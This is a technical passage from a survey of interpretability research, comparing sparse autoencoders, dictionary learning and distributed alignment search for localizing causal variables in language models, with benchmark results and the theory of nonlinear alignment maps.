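Encoders, like probes, can learn which features usually occur together and then fail on a new combination. The smallest example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues has three features in two dimensions, with strengths between 0 and 1. In training, feature 2 occurs with feature 1 and with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. The task is to tell whether feature 1's strength is above 0.5.

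Take directions 120 degrees apart, with a_1 twice as long as the others. A linear probe at right angles to a_2, suitably scaled, gives the reading

z_1 − z_3/2.

In training, feature 3 is always off when feature 1 is on, so the reading then equals z_1. When feature 1 is off, the reading is never positive. The probe therefore classifies every training example correctly. On the new combination, it outputs yes only if z_1 is above 0.5 + z_3/2. It misses half of the true cases and scores 75%, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues' general formula predicts. No linear probe can classify all three combinations correctly, because the correct boundary is parallel to a_2 for one pair and to a_3 for another. A non-negative sparse code gets all three right.

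In a similar toy setting, they also gave an SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 neurons. The SAE recovered the features almost perfectly on the training combinations, but on the new combination it assigned every state to features that had occurred together in training.

The larger experiments used 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten on at a time. In training, the target feature appeared only alongside features from one half of the list, and in the test only alongside features from the other half. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured recovery by the average correlation between each true strength and its best-matching recovered strength. They compared:

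- the oracle described earlier, in which FISTA finds a code for each state using the true directions;
- DL-FISTA, which has to learn the directions, and alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary;
- SAEs, which learn an encoder and a dictionary together.

The oracle's correlation was at least 0.83 on the new combinations at every size, so the problem is solvable with the right dictionary. DL-FISTA did well up to about 500 features, where it got 92% of test labels right and the linear probe got 83%. At 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's correlation fell to about 0.3. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw states.

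To test whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the poor recovery, they kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, but recovery barely improved. With either encoder, most SAEs reached correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while DL-FISTA, using its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. Changing FISTA's penalty on total strength helped a little. In one case it raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.4, which was still far below the oracle.

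Most SAEs learned directions that had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way. With 100 features, their cosine similarity with the true directions levelled off far below DL-FISTA's, which was above 0.9. The TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths, however, reached 0.93, and its correlation on new combinations was about 0.87.

With 5,000 features, this advantage disappeared. On average, only 3% of the ten features that the TopK SAE turned on were correct. A standard ReLU SAE turned on about 120 features, and fewer than 1% were correct. DL-FISTA did not find the right directions either, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25.

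This is good evidence that the dictionary is the main problem when there are a few hundred features, because another method finds a better dictionary from the same data. The evidence is weaker for larger dictionaries, because the experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training examples. With 5,000 features, each feature was active in only about ten examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that more data helped DL-FISTA but not SAEs, though they tested this with only 100 features.

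They then compared the methods on eight text classification tasks in two language models, training a classifier on the codes from each method:

| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Probe on raw states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

In Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the raw probe on six, but the differences are small. The Pythia dictionaries came from only 50,000 tokens, compared with 512 million in Nelson and colleagues' experiments. The tasks also don't withhold any combination of features, because no public benchmark does so for natural text. These results show that the method can run on dictionaries of 16,384 directions, but they don't show that it solves the problem with new combinations in a language model.

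A dictionary swap can avoid this problem because it encodes only the base and the source, which are both natural states. The swapped state often contains a new combination, but the swap doesn't require encoding it. New combinations still matter if the base or source contains one, or if someone encodes the swapped state afterwards to check what changed.

### Encoders that take several steps

A standard SAE encoder estimates the strengths of all features at once, so the estimate for each feature includes part of the strength of any feature that overlaps with it. Suppose the state is a_1 + 0.8a_2, where a_1 and a_2 are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.5. Their dot products with the state are 1.4 and 1.3, although the true strengths are 1 and 0.8.

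*Matching pursuit* picks the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution from the state, and repeats on what remains. Here it gives feature 1 a strength of 1.4, and then reads 0.6 for feature 2. The second reading no longer counts feature 1 twice, but the first is still too high, because matching pursuit never revises a strength after setting it. A swap that turned feature 1 off would then subtract 1.4a_1 and leave the feature at −0.4. *Orthogonal* matching pursuit avoids this by solving again for the strengths of all the chosen features after each choice.

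*Iterative hard thresholding* starts with a guess for the whole code. Each round reconstructs the state, measures how much of the error lies along each feature's direction, corrects all the feature strengths together, and keeps only the k largest. A feature chosen by mistake can drop out in a later round. Vompa built this into an SAE with learned step sizes. An SAE based on matching pursuit picks one feature per step, so its ideal number of steps depends on how many features are on, whereas iterative hard thresholding can take any number of steps for a given k.

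Vompa tried both on the vision model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, using at most 32 features per state. The table lists how much each model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced its states.

| Encoder | CLIP | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 rounds | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 rounds | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.020 | 0.041 |

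In CLIP, both iterative methods removed about half or more of the added loss. In Qwen, only matching pursuit helped much. Vompa attributes this to a few enormous strengths in language models, which matching pursuit subtracts before it looks for smaller ones. All the Qwen encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance, so the difference would not have shown up in that common measure of quality.

A better reconstruction still doesn't mean that the code has the right features. Nelson and colleagues also tried an encoder with five rounds of refinement. On synthetic data with random directions, separate training runs with this encoder agreed almost perfectly on which features were on, while runs of the same SAE without the extra rounds agreed on about two thirds of them. In Pythia-160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions they compared, but the worst agreement between runs.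 They attribute this to training difficulties. For a swap, agreement probably matters more than reconstruction, because the formula leaves the reconstruction error in place.

### Which entries carry the variable

Even a perfect dictionary doesn't identify which features make up a causal variable. If labels are available, one can build the dictionary from them. Makelov and colleagues did this for the name task in GPT-2 Small, with features for each name and for the order of the names. *SAGE* (2024) did the same at other places in the network, where edits with the labelled dictionary succeeded over 90% of the time. Edits with SAEs worked poorly there, even when they changed 16 features.

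In Makelov and colleagues' experiments, an SAE tended to learn only the stronger of two relevant properties, even if it was only slightly stronger, and it split binary properties into many features without clear meanings. Both effects, which they reproduced in toy models, make SAE entries harder to match to variables. No choice of entries can swap a missed property on its own, and swapping a split property requires the set T to include all of its pieces.

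Makelov and colleagues used a search to choose which features to remove and add for each prompt, so that they didn't have to assume SAE features match human concepts. This is a fair way to test control, but it doesn't localize a variable, because the set of features can change with every prompt. With enough changes, the search can copy the source. Localizing a variable requires fixing the set T in advance and testing it on new inputs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this by choosing up to five features on one set of examples and testing them on another set with different words and sentence templates.

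Choosing dictionary entries by their effect on the output shares some of DAS's weakness, but the search has far fewer options because it can't gradually tilt a direction until the output is right. In the three-neuron network from the previous section, every state is a multiple of (1, 0, 1). Nothing in those states would lead a sparse dictionary to include the misleading diagonal, which uses neuron 2, because that neuron is always zero. The dictionary wouldn't isolate neuron 3 either, because neurons 1 and 3 are always equal.

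### Splitting the state into subspaces without labels

One could look for groups of features that act like variables instead of finding every feature. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn start by observing that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, if the previous word is "the", it isn't any other word. Overlap does harm mainly between features that occur together, so a network might give each group of mutually exclusive features its own perpendicular subspace and use superposition only inside it.

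An ordinary subspace swap is enough for such a network. Only one feature in each group is on, so swapping the group's whole subspace replaces the base's value with the source's. This works however much the directions inside the group overlap, and it doesn't require knowing which feature is on.

Huang and Hahn first checked that networks can learn this arrangement. They trained a toy model to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. The two groups ended up in perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces.

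Their method, *neighbour distance minimisation*, looks for these subspaces using only the states. It rotates the state, cuts the coordinates into blocks, and measures how far each state is from its nearest neighbour within each block. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce these distances. They are smaller when each block contains only one group, because its points then lie along a few lines, whereas mixing groups spreads the points out. The method starts with small blocks and merges any two that still share too much information. In the toy model, it recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

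In GPT-2 Small, the researchers tested five pieces of information from known circuits, such as the previous word or the position of the repeated name. For each one, they patched every subspace in turn and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few of them. The score is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 if one subspace has all the effect. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE features and 0.21 for random ones.

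However, the 0.71 figure comes from the settings that did best on these same tests. It also averages raw effects with effects adjusted for the size and variance of each subspace. On the raw effects, SAE clusters scored higher for two of the five pieces of information. Even when an effect is concentrated in a subspace, that subspace could also contain other information.

A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B came closer to separating two variables, the model's stored knowledge and its use of a false statement in the prompt. The prompts stated something false, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked which prize he won. Qwen repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn then patched in states from prompts about an invented person, for whom Qwen had no stored knowledge. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace raised the rate of false answers to 100%. Patching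 the same subspace from prompts that lacked only the false statement did not change the rate of correct answers. A different 64-dimensional subspace affected the use of the false statement but not the stored knowledge.

Like DAS, the method only rotates the state, so it can't handle superposition between groups. If two groups overlap, the merging step would tend to join them into one block. The blocks are also coarse. Each starts with at least 32 dimensions, so GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional state can have at most 24 of them, and a variable with only a few values will usually share its block with something else.

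## How subspaces and dictionaries compare on language models

Several research groups have run subspace swaps and dictionary swaps on the same language models and scored them the same way. Most of these comparisons use facts about cities, because a city has several attributes that a good method should be able to change one at a time.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the test that most later work uses. To swap a country, they run a model on a prompt about Paris and replace the part of its state that supposedly encodes the country with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

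Each method gets two scores. *Cause* is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the source's value, and *isolation* is the share after which the other attributes keep the base's values. The overall score is the average of the two. A method whose swaps do nothing scores almost 100% on isolation and almost 0% on cause, so its overall score is about 50%.

The experiments used Llama2-7B, whose state has 4,096 dimensions, and 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Ordinary DAS trains only for cause, so Huang and colleagues added *multi-task DAS*, which also penalises a swap for changing any of the other attributes. The table gives overall scores in percent, on entities and on prompt wordings that were not in the training data. "Neurons" here are the individual numbers in the state.

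| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Only the two versions of DAS beat a swap that does nothing by more than five points. On new cities, ordinary DAS changed the country 83.8% of the time, but the other attributes kept their values only 30.1% of the time. Multi-task DAS changed the country 65.6% of the time and preserved the others 82.7% of the time. When the target was the language, the SAE swap preserved the other attributes 91.8% of the time, but this is weak evidence of isolation because the swap changed the language only 5% of the time.

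Even multi-task DAS could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and all five supervised methods struggled with the same pairs. Overlapping directions would explain this, because orthogonal swaps cannot separate them. Another possible explanation is that Llama computes the language from the country. Changing the country should then change the language too, and the isolation score would count a correct localization as a failure. An oblique swap could help distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues tested only orthogonal subspaces.

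The same difficulty is more extreme for verbs, where the goal was to change the past tense without changing the definition, pronunciation or third-person form. On new verbs, ordinary DAS changed the past tense 92.0% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 11.9% of the time. Multi-task DAS preserved them 88.4% of the time but changed the past tense only 1.2% of the time. If Llama stores which verb it has read and derives all four attributes from that, no swap at that point can change just one.

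Some of the successful subspaces were large. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions. They report that multi-task DAS scores well with about 4% of the state, but that larger sizes, such as 512 or 2,048, scored best for most attributes. A 2,048-dimensional subspace uses half of the state for one attribute.

### Choosing SAE features by their effect

The SAE in this comparison had avoidable disadvantages. Huang and colleagues trained it on only 100,000 sentences for each type of entity. They chose its features with a classifier that predicts the attribute, whereas DAS learns from the effect of each swap on the output. Their edit also discarded whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

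Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) removed the second disadvantage in an early test of public SAEs, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They used the same counterfactual outputs as DAS to train a *mask*, a set of switches that determine whether to swap each feature. The task was to separate a city's country from its continent. In the two layers with full results, DAS scored 94% to 96%, selected neurons 71% to 73%, and the best SAE 70% to 73%. The other three SAEs scored between 39% and 64%. Some of them damaged the state before any swap. When one SAE's reconstruction replaced the state in an early layer, GPT-2 could name almost none of the countries or continents.

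Those SAEs are now old, and the high DAS scores may partly reflect memorisation of the training cities. The "country" subspace took up 67% to 76% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, far more dimensions than the 40 training cities, and the test reused those cities in new pairs.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) with newer public SAEs, again choosing features with a trained mask. One task uses multiple-choice questions with four lettered options, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right option, then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is fourth in the source and second in the base, and the two prompts use different letters. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer with the *base's* fourth letter, which is not the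 right answer to either prompt.

These are the IIAs for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, using the best layer for each method and variable. The last column is for the carry in two-digit addition.

| Method | Answer position | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 83 | 64 | 70 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 73 | 80 | 59 | 64 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 74 | 54 | 57 | 56 |
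| Selected SAE features | 65 | 72 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| Whole state | 68 | 62 | 53 | 57 | 45 |

DAS did best on every variable here, and SAE features did no better than neurons. Half of the city prompts ask about the attribute being swapped and half ask about another, so an intervention that changes nothing again scores about 50%. Against that baseline, no method has isolated a city's country very well in Llama. DAS's result on the answer position is more convincing, because it scores 23 points higher than swapping the whole state and the correct output requires combining information from both prompts.

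### Newer dictionaries

SAE scores have improved since then. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds and ran a version of the city test on them, also with a trained mask. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did best on this test, although they were slightly worse at reconstructing states. On several other tasks in the benchmark, methods that don't use SAEs did better than all the SAEs.

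The highest recent score comes from Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It estimates the probability that each feature is on, and revises these estimates over ten rounds in which active features suppress others that overlap with them. It also adjusts the learning rule so that rare features don't learn more slowly than common ones. They tested it on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of up to 524,288 directions. At the largest size, the scores on the city test and its relatives were:

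| Dictionary | Overall score |
|---|---|
| BeFOND | 82.7% |
| Gemma Scope (public SAE) | 75.6% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 74.8% |
| Iterative inference with ordinary dictionary learning | 68.5% |

BeFOND's swaps changed the target attribute 80.0% of the time and preserved the others 85.4% of the time, so its high average doesn't come from leaving every attribute unchanged. BeFOND learned from 50 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. The last row suggests that iterative inference doesn't help much by itself, which fits the evidence from Barin-Pacela and colleagues that the dictionary is often the main problem.

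This changes the ranking among dictionaries, but not yet the ranking between dictionaries and DAS, because Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND only with other sparse dictionaries. In Mueller and colleagues' version of the test, DAS averaged 74%, but SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection averaged about 62% on the same language model, 13 points less than in Vafaii and colleagues' version. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable, and BeFOND's 82.7% doesn't show that it beats DAS. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same prompts, at the same layer, with the same training pairs.

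### More flexible subspaces

DAS has also become more flexible. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer to choose which tokens to swap between and which 128-dimensional subspace to use. This transformer reads a description such as "the country of a city", along with the language model's states for both prompts. On Llama3-8B, separate versions for the five entity types averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS.

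This version can read from one token in the source prompt and write to a different one in the base prompt. For cities with three-token names, it usually reads from the last token and writes to the second. Sun and colleagues argue that if a concept has a location, reading and writing should both happen there. A symmetric variant, which treats the two prompts alike, averaged 76.9%. Nearly all of the drop from the asymmetric version comes from verbs, where the score fell from 96% to 63%. On cities, the symmetric variant scored 84%, slightly higher than the asymmetric one and much higher than multi-task DAS, which scored 67%.

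Sun and colleagues also had to hide part of the base prompt from the second transformer. If the transformer had access to the part that identifies the attribute being asked about, it could make an effective swap whenever that was the target attribute and do nothing otherwise. This would earn a high score without finding where any attribute is stored. They still worry that a method this powerful could inject information into the language model instead of finding what is there.

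Another reason for caution is that the subspaces HyperDAS produces overlap almost entirely. It makes each one by reflecting the same fixed 128-dimensional subspace in a hyperplane, which leaves anything lying in the hyperplane unchanged. Each reflected subspace therefore shares at least 127 dimensions with the fixed one, and any two reflected subspaces share at least 126. So within one trained version, the swaps for a city's country and for its language replace almost the same part of the state. Any difference between their effects must come from the one or two remaining dimensions or from the choice of tokens. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors defining the reflections cluster by attribute, and suggest that this is why HyperDAS can separate attributes. They may be right, but the subspaces for different attributes are still at least 98% the same.

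### Why the scores don't settle how variables are stored

DAS should have an advantage over SAEs even if every state is a sparse sum of features, so these results are only weak evidence for perpendicular subspaces over sparse, overlapping features. DAS learns its directions from the same kind of counterfactual outputs used to score it. An SAE learns its directions by reconstructing states, and a mask can only choose among them. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods without such supervision. Part of its lead could also come from the tendency of learned swaps to exaggerate effects.

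A low SAE score may only mean that the dictionary is bad. Chaudhary and Geiger note about their own results that an SAE whose features spanned the subspaces DAS found could do as well as DAS. BeFOND's improvement over older SAEs on the same states also suggests that earlier scores reflected the training method more than the language model.

A high DAS score is also weak evidence against superposition. RAVEL scores at most six attributes per entity, and six orthogonal subspaces of 128 dimensions would take up only 768 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so they could easily fit without overlapping. Paris and Tokyo also differ in food, climate, population and spelling, and a "country" swap can carry over all of these differences without lowering the score. A better test would give orthogonal subspaces, oblique subspaces and dictionaries the same supervision, then increase the number of attributes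 scored at once. If overlap is the problem, the scores for orthogonal subspaces should fall first.

### Looking for the carry

The carry in an addition problem should be easier to find than a country because the carry is a single bit. In 1242 + 2333 = 3575, no carry enters the tens column. In 1247 + 2338 = 3585, the units add up to 15 and carry a 1. Replacing only the first problem's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 3575 to 3585.

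Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama and none in Gemma. They suggest that these models may lack this variable or store it nonlinearly, perhaps as an onion representation.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct using Boundless DAS, which learns the subspace's size as well as its direction. Dalton used 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems for training, 256 for choosing the layer and position, and 64 for the final test. In each pair, the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The best site tested was layer 7, just before the calculation of the target column. The table compares the model after supervised fine-tuning with the final model, which also went through preference training and reinforcement learning.

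| | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the region, out of 4,096 | 2,137 (52.2%) | 2,102 (51.3%) |
| Whole answer as predicted | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

In the fine-tuned model, replacing more than half of the state produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 attempts and disturbed other digits in 24, so it did not usefully localize the variable. The search also failed on the tuning pairs, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so overfitting wasn't the main problem.

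Dalton's linear probes predicted the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the state along a probe's direction had no more effect on the answer than pushing it equally far along random perpendicular directions. Dalton also copied whole states across eight consecutive tokens, after trying every layer boundary on 16 other problems. The best configuration, in layer 27, never produced the predicted answer in 64 trials. This makes it less likely that a slightly better rotation would have solved the problem, although it isn't an exact control for the learned region, which was in layer 7.

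Even perfect accuracy would have localized the carry only to within half of the state. A region that large probably contains parts of many other variables, and specifying its orientation takes about 4.2 million numbers, far more than 1,024 training pairs could determine. If the boundaries started near the middle, sizes so close to 50% could also mean that training hardly moved them. If such a region worked, the next step would be to shrink it until it stopped working, and to check that swapping the *other* half left the carry unchanged.

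Olmo may still represent the carry despite this failure. As Dalton says, the carry might be spread over several tokens or stored nonlinearly, or the search might have missed it. The digits of the base problem also remain in the prompt after a swap, so later layers could compute the old carry again, much as Grant and colleagues' small transformers recomputed their counts.

The hypothesis could also be wrong. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds numbers using circles with periods such as 10 and 100, and a circle of period 100 can give the last two digits of a sum without a separate carry. The probes wouldn't rule this out, because a probe with access to the digits can work out the carry even if the model never does.

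### Neurons and overlap in the residual stream

The swaps in this section act on the *residual stream*, the main state that every layer reads from and adds to. Individual neurons may mix unrelated concepts less than researchers have assumed, but that wouldn't directly show how much features overlap in the residual stream. Each neuron in a feed-forward block writes to it along its own direction. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons write into 768 dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, even if every neuron represents only one concept. The interference from a swap depends on the angles between those directions and on which neurons are active together.

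## Nonlinear alignment maps and how far to constrain them

If Olmo stores the carry nonlinearly, no rotation will isolate it. We can easily extend DAS to such cases by replacing the rotation with any learned invertible function. But a flexible enough function makes swaps succeed even in networks that don't contain the variable, so the result depends on how tightly we restrict the function.

### Swapping in curved coordinates

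An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function that turns the d numbers of a state into d new coordinates. The researcher gives each causal variable its own block of these coordinates. To swap a variable, we apply φ to the base and the source, replace the variable's block in the base's coordinates with the source's, and map the result back:

h' = φ⁻¹[Dφ(h_s) + (I − D)φ(h_b)].

D again picks out the block. If φ is a rotation, the intervention is ordinary DAS. If φ is any other invertible matrix, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* allows, the swap can be oblique. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses a nonlinear φ to steer language models by adding a chosen amount to a coordinate instead of swapping it.

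Suppose a network stores two variables, x and y, as h = (x, y + x²). A base with x = 1 and y = 0 has the state (1, 1), and a source with x = 3 and y = 5 has the state (3, 14). Replacing only the base's x with the source's should give (3, 9). No fixed linear edit does this for every pair, because the second number has to change by the difference between the squares of the two x values. But the map φ(h_1, h_2) = (h_1, h_2 − h_1²) recovers x and y. After the swap, the base's coordinates under φ are (3, 0), and φ⁻¹ turns them into (3, 9).

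To learn φ from data, Sutter and colleagues used a *reversible residual network* (RevNet), a stack of steps that each compute a learned function of one half of the coordinates and add the result to the other half. The first half doesn't change, so one can undo the step by computing the same function again and subtracting the result. Training works as in DAS, with the original network frozen.

### Curvature without extra room

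We can split d coordinates into at most d non-empty blocks, so one alignment map can hold at most d variables. Giving φ more outputs wouldn't help, because no continuous invertible function maps a d-dimensional space onto a space with more dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary can assign more than d strengths to a state, but it relies on nearly all of them being zero. An alignment map has to be invertible on every state, so even a nonlinear one can't hold more than d variables.

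This limit applies to variables, not to features. One coordinate can hold several features if they never occur together. In the earlier triangle, with three directions 120 degrees apart, suppose features 2 and 3 are never on at the same time. We can define an alignment map by its inverse:

φ⁻¹(c_1, c_2) = c_1 a_1 + ReLU(c_2) a_2 + ReLU(−c_2) a_3.

The first coordinate is the strength of feature 1. The second is the strength of feature 2 when it is positive, and of feature 3 when it is negative. With a_2 as the base and a_1 as the source, the coordinates are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which φ⁻¹ maps to a_1 + a_2, the intended state. With a_3 as the base, the same map gives a_1 + a_3, so it gets both pairs right, which no fixed linear edit did.

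So an invertible map can handle some cases of superposition, but this one has only two blocks for three features. Swapping feature 2 as a separate variable would require a different map, in which features 1 and 3 share a coordinate, and would work only if those two never occurred together. Fitting a separate map for each variable avoids the limit of d. But then no single set of coordinates describes all the variables, and the result of swapping several of them can depend on the order of the swaps.

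### Any algorithm can fit any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that swaps prove nothing if φ can be any invertible function. For every network that solves a task, and every algorithm for that task, there is an alignment map under which every swap gives the output the algorithm predicts. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- **The inputs are countable**, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
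- **Different inputs give different states in every layer.** Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. ReLU layers can violate it, but a check of 1.28 million inputs to their equality network, repeated ten times, found no two with the same state.
- **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some state in that layer makes the network give it, without a tie. Some language models may have tokens that they can never rank first, but this seems rare.
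- **The network is big enough.** Each variable gets one coordinate, in layers that respect the order in which the algorithm computes them, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over. A layer of width d can therefore hold at most d − 1 variables.
- **The network solves the task** when nobody intervenes.

The proof turns φ into a lookup table. The states that occur naturally are countable and the real numbers are not, so φ can give each natural state a different value in *every* coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the entire input, so we can assign any of them to "the left pair matches" and its value will determine whether the left pair matches.

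Swapping that coordinate produces a mixture, in which one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No natural state has these coordinates, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends them. We work out what the algorithm would output for this base and source, then pick a state that makes the network produce that output. Because the network is continuous, each output has a region of such states, with more than enough to give every mixture a different one. The leftover coordinate still identifies the base when a swap replaces all the variables at once.

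This construction is the most extreme form of the hidden pathways problem. The map φ computes the entire algorithm, the network only turns a chosen state into an answer, and every mixture goes to a state that the network never produces by itself.

Philosophers of computation have faced a similar problem. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount that early theories counted a physical system as running a computation if some mapping matched the system's states to the computation's. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy.

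One of their examples shows that a much simpler map can raise the question. A circuit for hierarchical equality stores two bits, D_1 for whether the left pair matches and D_2 for the final answer, and its output copies D_2. If we replace D_2 with a new bit that is true when D_1 and D_2 agree, the new bit is true exactly when the right pair matches. In these coordinates, the circuit has one variable for each pair, and swapping either variable works perfectly.

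D_1 has no effect on the output in the original circuit, so swapping "the left pair matches" works only because the map also rewrites D_2. Whether the circuit contains the variable depends on which maps we accept, and this map is nothing like a giant lookup table.

### What trained maps can fit

Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps on real networks, because a theorem about lookup tables might not matter in practice. For the hierarchical equality task, they trained a ten-layer RevNet on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones. IIA had dropped in the third layer under linear maps, but with the RevNet it was nearly perfect in all three layers for both algorithms that use a match. The variables may therefore only become harder to find with a rotation in later layers, rather than disappear as the linear result had suggested.

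The RevNet also exceeded 80% IIA on networks with random weights, which can't solve the task. In these networks, the first hidden state is the 16 input numbers multiplied by a 16-by-16 matrix, so even an untrained layer keeps all the information about the four objects. The RevNet probably learned to compare the objects itself and then shift the hidden state towards the right answer.

For the algorithm that copies the first object forward, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The RevNet seems to have been too small, since it reached over 99% on a training set of 1,000 swaps but at most 55% on the full training set. The trained network also moves inputs closer together if they agree on which pairs match. In the third layer, the closest two states with the same two truth values were about 45 times closer than the closest two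 that differed in at least one, compared with about twice as close in the input. A map therefore has to vary very sharply to tell individual objects apart.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithms they knew. They used two algorithms that combine three comparisons, A, B and C, and always give the same output. The first computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The second computes B and "A or C", then checks whether both are true. They trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, with the variables stored in the second layer. In that layer, linear maps perfectly fitted the algorithm each network was trained to use, while the other algorithm reached only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. RevNets fitted both algorithms almost perfectly in both networks.

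This is the best evidence that restricting the map can make it more informative. But the training had put each variable into its own group of neurons, which is ideal for a linear map. The test doesn't show that linear maps would find the right algorithm in a network that stores its variables on curves.

The other experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters to predict "Mary" or "John". The proposed variable is whether the names come in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. Each swap replaced half the coordinates in the middle layer. RevNets reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. They also fitted, though less well, the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, neither of which had learned the task.

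The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet alignment map had near-perfect IIA throughout, including before training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's task accuracy, though it was sometimes higher, and came close to perfect only at the end.

The untrained models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the theorem doesn't predict these results. But that assumption matters only when the base and source are the same, because φ⁻¹ then undoes φ and the model gives its usual wrong answer. The tests use swaps between different inputs, where the map has much more freedom. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA would catch these cases, but not a false account of a network that solves the task.

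### Generalisation helps, but only some kinds

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. That map may not be learnable from limited data, and it may not work on new inputs. A lookup table, for example, would fail on any input that wasn't in it. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to study which computation a system implements.

However, the learned maps did generalise to new random objects in the equality test and to new sentences in the Pythia test. This does not show that they found the network's own variable, because a map that has learned to solve the task on its own can pass such tests just as easily.

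When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the RevNet failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, its IIA was still perfect, and a linear map did reasonably well. The RevNet's earlier success on the untrained model therefore probably depended on having seen the same names in training. Testing on new sentences with old names was not enough to reveal this, and nobody knows in advance what a test set for another task will need to change.

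Failure to fit a map is also hard to interpret. In one run on the smallest Pythia model, the RevNet's loss barely changed between training steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. If the researchers had stopped at step 5,000, they might have concluded that no good map existed. In one of five other training runs of the largest model, they never found a good map even though the model had learned the task, and they attribute this to the training of the map.

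### Linear maps are safer but not safe

Restricting φ to linear functions blocks the theorem's construction, but it also rules out codes that networks use. A linear map can't isolate one position in a pure magnitude code, or separate the mean from the spread on Llama's curved surface. If a linear search fails, the variable may be absent or may be encoded nonlinearly.

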